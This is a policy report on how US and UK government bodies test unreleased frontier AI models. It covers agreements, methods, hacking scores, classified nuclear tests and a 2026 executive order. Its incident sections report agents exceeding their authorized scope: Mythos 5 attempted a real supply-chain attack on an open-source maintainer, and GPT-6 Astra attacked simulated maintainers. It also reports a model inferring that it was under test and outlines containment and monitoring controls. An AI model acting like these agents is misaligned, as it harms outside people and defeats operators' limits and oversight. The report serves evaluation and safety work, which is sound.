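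The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defends replacing the 2024 memorandum on grounds that concern the government's own use of AI. It says the memorandum burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. It does not criticize testing models before release, but section 3.3 was dropped with the rest of the memorandum, and the replacement, NSPM-11, has no equivalent. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, not including the commerce secretary. The new memorandum mostly requires testing of systems that national-security agencies adopt. The exception is joint red-team exercises with willing companies, which come under a clause on protecting American AI from theft and attack.

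Commerce still has a role in testing, but on a different basis. Its testing center was renamed CAISI in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* quotes Lutnick presenting the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". It also reports that the center's main work has hardly changed, since it still evaluates frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. All three were on Biden's 2024 list, but the article's description doesn't include discrimination or free expression, which Biden had also wanted testers to consider.

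The center has kept its functions, though it still lacks a firm legal basis. Lawmakers have drafted bills to make it permanent, but none had passed as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A commerce secretary can therefore redirect it without asking Congress, as Lutnick did.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

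NIST released more detail than it had in 2024. CAISI can evaluate models before release, assess them afterward and do related research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but that wording doesn't specify which companies hold back, or on which models. Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

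The stated purpose also changed. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety and about building on Biden's order and the companies' earlier pledges. In 2026 it wrote about national security and added the aim of giving government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The 2026 announcement doesn't mention UK AISI, but Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the institute. The article quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, who expected the work to include testing the company's frontier models and assessing its safeguards.

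NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first memoranda were signed 20 months earlier, from a small office. The total is hard to interpret further because NIST didn't explain whether testing one model for both hacking and biology counts as one evaluation or two. It also didn't say how many of the tests took place before release, so the total doesn't show how much early access the government has had.

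The agreements also did not cover every developer. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, but *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models seven weeks later. Because the system was voluntary, officials could publicly ask Meta to join, but the company could take its time.

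The announcement was soon removed from the Commerce Department's website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that by May 11 the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's own site. Neither Commerce nor the White House responded immediately to Rozen's request for an explanation. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* links the removal to a fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to industry over who should control AI policy. That may be right, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The program seems to have continued after the removal, because the White House was still trying to recruit Meta in June.

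The center also seems to be publishing less about its findings. On June 30, 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House's national cyber director and the head of its science office, asking for CAISI to *resume* publishing its evaluations of frontier models. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presents the request as a matter of American competitiveness. Without published evaluations, the government is the only source for the total of 40.

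As of November 2026, officials at the center, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, a request that raised concerns about the center's independence, according to an Associated Press story carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Some reporting to the White House was always part of the design. Under section 3.3, the institute owed the national security adviser its test feedback and the president a yearly report. Those duties were public and had set contents and deadlines, whereas an informal request leaves no public record of what the White House asks for or what the testers send back.

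## How do government testers examine an unreleased model, and what have they found?

The most detailed public accounts of government testing are two joint reports from late 2024 by the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and its British counterpart (UK AISI), and several posts that UK AISI published in 2026. Nearly all the newest results are British, because the American agency now seems to publish little. The 2024 reports are out of date as evidence about current AI, but they are still the best guide to the testing method because they describe it in detail, including the bugs.

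### From agreement to report

A test begins with an agreement about which version of the model the testers will get, for how long and with which safeguards. A thorough examination requires at least two versions, one with reduced safeguards and the one the public will get. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied in 2024 lacked some of the protections planned for the public version, according to US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

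A language model only produces text, so the testers write software that turns the text into actions. The model and this software together form an *agent*. In the 2024 tests, the software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps taken so far. The model replied with a command, such as one to list the files on a computer. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached the message limit.

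The next step is elicitation. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they tried the agent on practice tasks, checked the results for problems and adjusted the prompts before running the real tasks. They kept the practice tasks separate because tuning an agent on the real ones would inflate its score. Many of the problems were mundane, such as a programming tool that kept timing out. In the o1 test, the model had trouble calling its tools and formatting its output, so the testers added ways for the agent to recover from errors and ran the full set of tasks again. UK AISI found that fixing two faults in the Claude test raised the model's performance, and it suspected that further improvements were possible.

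Most of the hacking tasks were *capture-the-flag* challenges, a competition format in which the player has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark the answer instantly. An attacker can also see at once whether a break-in has worked, and try again if it hasn't, so the testers usually counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, a measure they call Pass@10. This is generous to the model, because one with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten.

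To put the scores in context, the testers gave the same tasks to models that were already public, which helps show whether the new model would add much to what criminals can already get. They also compared the models with people, using 40 public hacking challenges for which US AISI knew how long the first human team had taken to solve each one in competition. None of the models in either 2024 test solved a challenge that had taken the first team longer than 75 minutes. The institutes call these times a rough proxy for human ability, since the teams differed in size and ordinary people don't enter such competitions.

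Both institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before each model's release, but customers were already using the models by the time the institutes published their reports. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their report on it on November 19. OpenAI released o1 on December 5. The *o1 System Card* (2024), which OpenAI published that day, mentioned the government tests but left out the results, which the institutes published 13 days later. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether either model was safe to release.

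### The 2024 tests of Claude and o1

Both pre-release tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. For o1, specialists at the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped US AISI with the hacking tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

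The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model from the same round in parentheses. A "non-expert" has technical skills but little security knowledge, such as a typical software engineer. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience.

| Task set | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges, ten attempts of up to 100 messages each | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
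| UK AISI: hacking, non-expert level, ten attempts | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK AISI: hacking, apprentice level, ten attempts | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US AISI: nine AI-development tasks, where 100% equals the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. UK AISI had only 14 apprentice-level tasks in the Claude round, so 36% is five solved tasks and 29% is four. The clearest result in the table is from the public hacking challenges, where o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of the others could do. Even o1's score has a standard error of eight percentage points, which reflects how much it might have changed with a different selection of tasks.

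Another reason for caution is that the upgraded Claude's scores changed between November, when it was the new model, and December, when it was a comparison model. Its score rose from 36% to 46% on the apprentice-level tasks and fell from 57% to at most 49% on AI development. The model was nominally the same, so the most likely causes are chance and changes in the tests. In November, US AISI allowed five attempts at each AI-development task, each with up to 60 messages, and an attempt could in theory last 10 hours. In December, it allowed ten attempts of up to 100 messages or two hours of computing. The changes in Claude's scores are about as large as most of the gaps between models in the table. The o1 report also contains a clear error. Its overview gives o1 46% on the apprentice-level tasks, but its detailed results give 36%. The table uses 36% because NIST's summary does too.

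In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, for which earlier researchers had recorded the scores of people with PhD-level expertise. Claude did worse than the experts at planning experiments that copy DNA, understanding laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures, but matched them at reading tables. With programming tools, it slightly outscored them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 came close to the experts on the sequence questions when it had tools. When the testers rewrote some of those questions so that o1 had to supply its own answer, its score generally fell, partly because the marking was strict. In one case, the testers marked o1's answer of 380 as wrong because the answer key had 379.

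It is unclear how well such scores predict weapons risk. A model that answers questions well may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, and US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk. It recommended studies in which people try laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. UK AISI ran its own biology tests on both models but did not publish the results.

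Red-teamers at both institutes have found weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude and other models. Developers work to fix such weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes checking that methods found in earlier testing no longer work.

### Why the scores were probably too low

Government tests are more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them. Testers have little time, whereas users have months to discover what a model can do. UK AISI said it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, and a determined attacker might spend more.

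The testers could partly check whether allowing more messages would have changed the results. When US AISI counted only the challenges Claude had solved within 50 messages instead of 100, Claude's success rate fell by less than one percentage point, which suggests that extra messages wouldn't have helped it much. But o1 kept solving more challenges as the number of messages rose, after the other models had leveled off. A limit that was about right for Claude was therefore probably too low for o1.

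UK AISI also ran some tests by hand. When Claude failed a task on its own, a tester gave it hints or corrected its course to find out how much help it needed. One task required the model to find and exploit three flaws. Claude consistently found two of them, but even with further hints it could not exploit the flaw in the encryption, which was the core of the task. Knowing how much help a model needs is more useful to a government than knowing only that it failed, because real attackers work alongside the model, and a model that scores low on automatic tests could need only one hint to succeed.

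### The 32-step attack

Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to move from one computer to the next, and an error at any step can end the attack. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

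UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each run could use up to 100 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving with more tokens at that limit.

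UK AISI soon received a newer version of the model under the same name. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by UK AISI in May, reports that this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation involving the equipment that controls industrial plants, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version had failed that simulation, but it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers. UK AISI describes only the first Mythos test as "pre-deployment". It reported the results of that test six days after Anthropic announced the model, while Anthropic was still withholding it from the public.

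The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and the older one in 3 of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. If each version's runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to about 65% for the older version and from about 26% to about 88% for the newer one. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur in only 2.5% of ten-run tests, and at 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, so both versions could have the same true success rate. If they did, chance would split nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time.

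The completed run of "Cooling Tower" is therefore better evidence of improvement than the doubling from 3 to 6. GPT-5.5's result is just as uncertain. An earlier UK AISI report credited it with 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and a change of one run could easily be due to chance.

More runs would help, but they take time and money. A tester needs about 80 runs to measure a success rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points. At 100 million tokens each, that is 8 billion tokens for one model on one simulated network. A cheaper option is to compare the average number of steps completed, which gives more credit to a run that gets stuck at step 31 than to one that gets stuck at step 3. But Mythos Preview's lead of 22 steps to 16 over Opus 4.6 is an average over the same ten runs, so it has some of the same uncertainty.

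The simulated company was also easier to attack than most real ones. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems once it is inside, but UK AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes another argument from skeptics, that GPT-5.5 roughly matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its launch did not lead to a disaster. This is a fair point against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because criminals may need time to learn how to use a new tool and the public version of a model usually has filters that the test version lacks.

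UK AISI's smaller hacking tasks are too easy for the newest models. UK AISI uses these tasks to estimate the longest job, measured in a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The tasks can therefore show only that its ability is above the highest level they can measure.

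### The July 2026 incident

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. The institute found that some of the agents it was testing had taken action against real people and organizations on the live internet. It had run the evaluation 122 times with several models, and agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of those runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then it had been going on for up to three days. UK AISI's technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, dates the activity to July 25–28.

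In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge through a *supply-chain attack*, which puts malicious code into a component that other people's software uses. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. All the attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no real harm. Mythos 5 took most of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that UK AISI had not expected behavior this severe. At least for Mythos 5, this was not a pre-release test, because Anthropic had released the model in June.

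The setup made such behavior possible. According to OpenAI, UK AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It also turned off the filters that block hacking requests, to measure what the models could do without them. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, but it never specified what they were allowed to do online. The technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards and the missing instructions, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

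The missing instructions were an oversight. Internet access and disabled filters are harder to give up because they make a test realistic. A government that cut off internet access and left the filters on would run a safer test but learn less about what a criminal could do with the model.

The incident also suggests that a few runs may not be enough for a test. If agents misbehave in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, a tester who tries only ten runs has roughly a 40% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

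### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated maintainers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured this kind of behavior in a simulation, where no real person is at risk. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported on September 28, 2026, that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

UK AISI published its own post more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on September 3, but the public could learn of the problem sooner because OpenAI's safety documents for the release described the test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by the software security company Socket, describes the test from those documents, in which Astra targeted simulated maintainers of open-source projects. OpenAI disclosed less for o1 in 2024, when its release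 documents left out the government results.

OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, based partly on its own simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks like those its staff assign. According to Socket, Astra did something seriously wrong 34 times in that simulation and Sol 73 times. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI measured behavior mainly in everyday programming, while UK AISI looked specifically for supply-chain attacks. OpenAI's result is probably more relevant to a company that wants help with its billing software, while UK AISI's is more relevant to anyone planning to let Astra attack test systems unsupervised.

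All of these results are harder to interpret if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In one experiment, an agent worked out UK AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though UK AISI had taken initial countermeasures. The experiment is summarized on RSSEverything, which mirrors UK AISI's news feed.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can look safer than it is, but it can also look more dangerous. UK AISI is unsure to what extent Mythos 5 realized in July that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the GitHub maintainer was part of the exercise, it may have done something it would not have done in ordinary work. Similarly, Astra may have attacked the simulated maintainers because it could tell they were simulated. If so, the simulation overstates how often it would attack real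 ones. That would be little reassurance, though, because an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can harm real people, as the July incident shows.

### The October 2026 incident practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while an organization trains or evaluates AI agents. The NIST center now called CAISSI helped write them, drawing on its experience testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov. The practices use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

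The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. The AI is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The limits can be "explicit or implicit" (quoted in the National Law Review), which would cover the July case, where UK AISI had meant the agents to attack only the simulated network but had given them no rules for the internet. The definition excludes actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking. The document also adds a category for near misses, which are events that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one.

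Testers' most important precautions come before the test starts. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should give each agent only the access it needs, run it on disposable computers, let it reach only approved internet addresses through a monitored gateway, and make sure they can shut it down quickly. During the test, they should use monitoring that the agents cannot interfere with and place decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes outside its boundary.

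This advice might have helped in July, since a list of approved addresses would have kept the agents off most of the internet. But it would not necessarily have stopped the worst case. GitHub hosts many of the tools that a hacker would want to download, so a tester might well approve it. The gateway would then have to let an agent download code but stop it from opening an account or writing to a maintainer. This is possible, but only if someone anticipates those actions.

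After an incident, the testers should keep the model's weights and the logs, have people and models from a different family check the key facts, and pause similar agents. Before restarting, they should confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. Under the practices, organizations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, then voluntarily share information with CAISSI and the NSA. If an agent escaped from one of CAISSI's own evaluations, CAISSI would be both the organization that had the incident and one of the two bodies meant to hear about it. The main check on a government tester would be independent outside auditors, which the document lists among its recommended preparations.

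The practices are voluntary and, as American guidance, have no authority over UK AISI, which had published its own account on October 1 of the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The National Law Review still expects the practices to become the standard for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

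## Why is some testing classified, and how is it done?

A computer can mark most hacking tests because a break-in either works or fails, but it can't mark answers about bomb design that way. If a tester without a security clearance asks Larkspur how to shape a part of a nuclear weapon and the model replies with measurements, the tester can't tell whether they are right. A weapon designer could, but confirming them would give the tester a secret. Even saying which of five answers was closest would reveal secret information. An unclassified test can therefore show that a model is willing to discuss weapons, but not whether its answers would help anyone build one.

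American law makes it harder to test what models know about nuclear weapons. Most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is *restricted data* from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. The government interprets this rule as applying no matter who produced the information, so if a model worked out a real design detail, the transcript on the tester's laptop could be restricted data before anyone had read it.

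The courts have never fully settled whether the doctrine covers private people's own work. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case that year after others published similar material. A language model might likewise combine public facts into something the government considers secret.

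Secrecy matters less in other fields. Scientific journals contain much of what is known about dangerous viruses, though not what the government knows about a particular group's attempts to grow one. In hacking, the sensitive information is often a specific flaw. A test built on a flaw that only the NSA knew about would reveal that flaw to the developer.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The best-known classified tests are those the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear-weapons agency, ran on Anthropic's Claude models, starting in April 2024. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to have a model evaluated in a Top Secret environment. It had released the first model tested, Claude 3 Sonnet, a month before the tests began, so that model's classified testing was not pre-deployment.

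The company made the work public that November. By then the pilot covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations that could run their own tests.

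After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

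The NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats, so they measured the classifier's accuracy on invented conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

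The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and never flagged a harmless one. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first misreported the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed as harmless conversations labeled harmful.

The classifier raised no false alarms, so all its errors were missed harmful prompts. These errors were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) must have been harmful. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the classifier's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

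Even a low false-alarm rate would matter, because almost nobody who asks about nuclear physics is building a bomb. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten come from people trying to build a weapon. At a rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic has published one example of a correct catch, in which its own red-teamers sent dangerous-looking prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would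 detect a skilled spy who avoided the usual vocabulary. The invented prompts may not show this either, since they drew on the same agency's expertise as the list of signs.

The classifier is meant to flag conversations that seem dangerous, whereas the secret tests examined whether Claude's answers could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic published the classifier's detection rate, but the public still doesn't know how much information about bombs Claude could provide.

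### What happened in 2026

On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, O'Brien and Toropin reported for the Associated Press. Agencies had six months to phase it out. The order resulted from a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, not from the nuclear work. But an NNSA spokesperson confirmed that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

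An order to stop using Claude does not necessarily stop officials from testing it. That May, the Commerce Department's center described its own arrangement with Anthropic as ongoing. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether the nuclear tests continued.

Anthropic's safety reports, called system cards, contain weak evidence that nuclear testing had stopped. The contents page of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The corresponding section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, covers only chemical and biological risks. The evidence is weak because Sonnet 5 was less capable than models Anthropic had already assessed, and the company skipped expert red-teaming even for biology. Still, if the NNSA did lose access, the government would have lost its nuclear experts'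 view of a leading model because of a dispute about military contracts.

### Building classified testing across the government

Before the NNSA and Anthropic started, President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 had already told the Energy Department to develop tools for judging whether AI models could produce nuclear threats. A year later, the White House memorandum of October 2024 tried to make classified testing routine. It assigned the hacking tests to the NSA's AI Security Center, which was to measure how far a misused model could speed up an attack. (The NSA's later benchmark for covered models comes from the June 2026 order.)

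The orders to the Energy Department required its NNSA to build facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, using restricted data and classified information about threats. The NNSA also had to create automated tests, update them regularly, and build an interface for experts to question models by hand. It had to work out the technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the facilities quickly, whether they were government-owned, freely downloadable or proprietary. For chemical and biological weapons, the department had until July 21, 2025, to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests.

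The 30 days allowed for the first nuclear evaluation began only when the NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level". The time spent getting it there did not count, so an evaluation could meet the deadline and still come months after release. The orders lapsed with the memorandum in June 2026, though agencies could keep whatever they had built.

Nuclear, biological and hacking expertise sits in different agencies, so testing a single model may require several of them. The US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024 to bring them together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were:

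- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the cybersecurity agency CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The institute chaired the group until its successor, CAISI, took over. The group's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological threats, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests and carry out joint red-team exercises. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024).

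NIST counted more than ten member agencies as of May 2026. In its March slides, NIST (2026) listed only the center, the Department of Homeland Security and its agency CISA, the Energy and Defense departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Either several agencies joined between March and May or NIST counted differently.

NIST says the agreements that the center announced in May 2026 "support testing in classified environments". This wording allows classified tests but does not show that any have taken place under the agreements. Settling the terms in advance could still save time, because lawyers would not have to start negotiating when a worrying model appears.

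### Getting a model into a secure facility

A developer can get its model onto a classified network in two ways. It can give the government a copy of the weights to install on government machines, or it can use a cloud company that already runs separate, secure data centers for the government.

Anthropic got its model onto classified systems through the cloud services of Amazon, a major investor. Amazon had built secure computing for the intelligence agencies after beginning a partnership in 2013, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A developer without such a partner would probably take longer to get its model onto those systems, which could leave the government knowing most about the best-connected companies.

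Restricted data requires further approval. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that an agency spokesperson called it the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for this type of data. The NNSA presented it as support for the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science. The cloud could presumably host model tests too, though the agency did not announce any.

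Speed is a concern throughout the process. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, told an Amazon conference that the government could no longer live with a procurement cycle of five to seven years. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Claude 3 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in under four months, and someone has to move each new version into the classified environment and check that it works.

A model may also perform worse on a sealed network, where it cannot search the web or download tools. Testers therefore have to supply whatever it would normally fetch. If they supply less, they will underestimate what a criminal with an ordinary internet connection could do with the model.

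### Cleared experts and uncleared engineers

Few people know both about bombs and about how to get the best performance out of a model. In the unclassified tests of 2024, faults in tool use and formatting lowered the models' performance until the testers fixed them. The developer's engineers might spot such a fault in minutes, but most of them cannot read the transcript of a classified test.

Security clearances generally go only to US citizens, but the 2024 memorandum credited immigrants with much of the American AI industry's strength. The memorandum encouraged agencies to use faster clearance procedures to recruit AI specialists. That would help clear people the government hired, but most of the developer's own engineers would still lack clearances.

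Suppose NNSA experts ask Larkspur 40 secret questions and find that six of its answers would really help a weapon builder. The experts can tell the company's few cleared employees which six, but those employees cannot tell the safety engineers. The engineers could make Larkspur refuse anything resembling nuclear engineering, which would frustrate students and power-plant operators, or they could work from a list of warning signs like the one the NNSA gave Anthropic. Either way, the engineers would need the NNSA to repeat its questions to find out whether the fix had worked.

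### Is the secrecy worth the loss of outside checks?

Testers have good reasons for secrecy even where the law does not require it. Published test questions can end up in later models' training data, and a model that has memorized the answers will score well without having the skill. A public ranking of models by how much they help with weapons would also show a terrorist which one to use.

But secrecy also hides mistakes. The institutes' 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 gave two different scores for the same set of hacking tasks, and outsiders could notice because both were published. Only a few cleared readers could catch such an error in a secret report, and they might have no reason to look. The agencies and companies also have interests at stake. An alarming result may help an agency that wants a larger role, and a company may benefit from announcing that government nuclear experts have examined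 its model, whatever they found. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting important AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The public has to take secret test results on the same kind of faith.

Classified tests can be checked in some ways without releasing secrets. One of the taskforce's ten national laboratories could repeat another's test and grade the answers without seeing the other's grades. The agency could publish the model's version, the number of questions and attempts, whether the safeguards were on, and how often two experts gave the same grade. These details would not help anyone build a weapon, although an overall score might reveal which models to seek out.

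The 2024 memorandum required the Energy Department to report to the president each year, which provided a check only within the government. Outsiders can work out from three percentages in Anthropic's account of the classifier that the test contained few harmless prompts. They cannot do the same for the NNSA's tests of Claude itself, because neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have published any scores.

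## What does the June 2026 executive order ask of developers?

The NNSA's nuclear tests grew out of an arrangement between one agency and one company, whereas Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a standing procedure for developers in general. The procedure covers only hacking, so a model that could coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. The order asks, but does not require, developers of the strongest hacking models to show them to the government early and to let officials help choose who receives them next.

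### The text of Section 3

Section 3 deals with unreleased models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. They had to consult NIST, whose testing center had signed the agreements of 2024 and May 2026, but the order gave that center no separate role.

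The Federal Register text is less clear than most summaries about what the NSA director decides. One sentence requires the agencies to "determine the threshold", and the next reserves "such a determination" for the director, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Taken literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) think it means the director decides which models are covered. In practice the director probably does both, since the order names nobody else to judge individual models.

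Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, then work with them to select the trusted partners who receive the model next. The order requires protections for this access, mostly for the developer's benefit, such as confidentiality and respect for intellectual property. The order leaves the details open, and Ropes & Gray advises companies to study the terms before opting in. Developers that take part may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the sensitive details that agencies collect could attract attackers.

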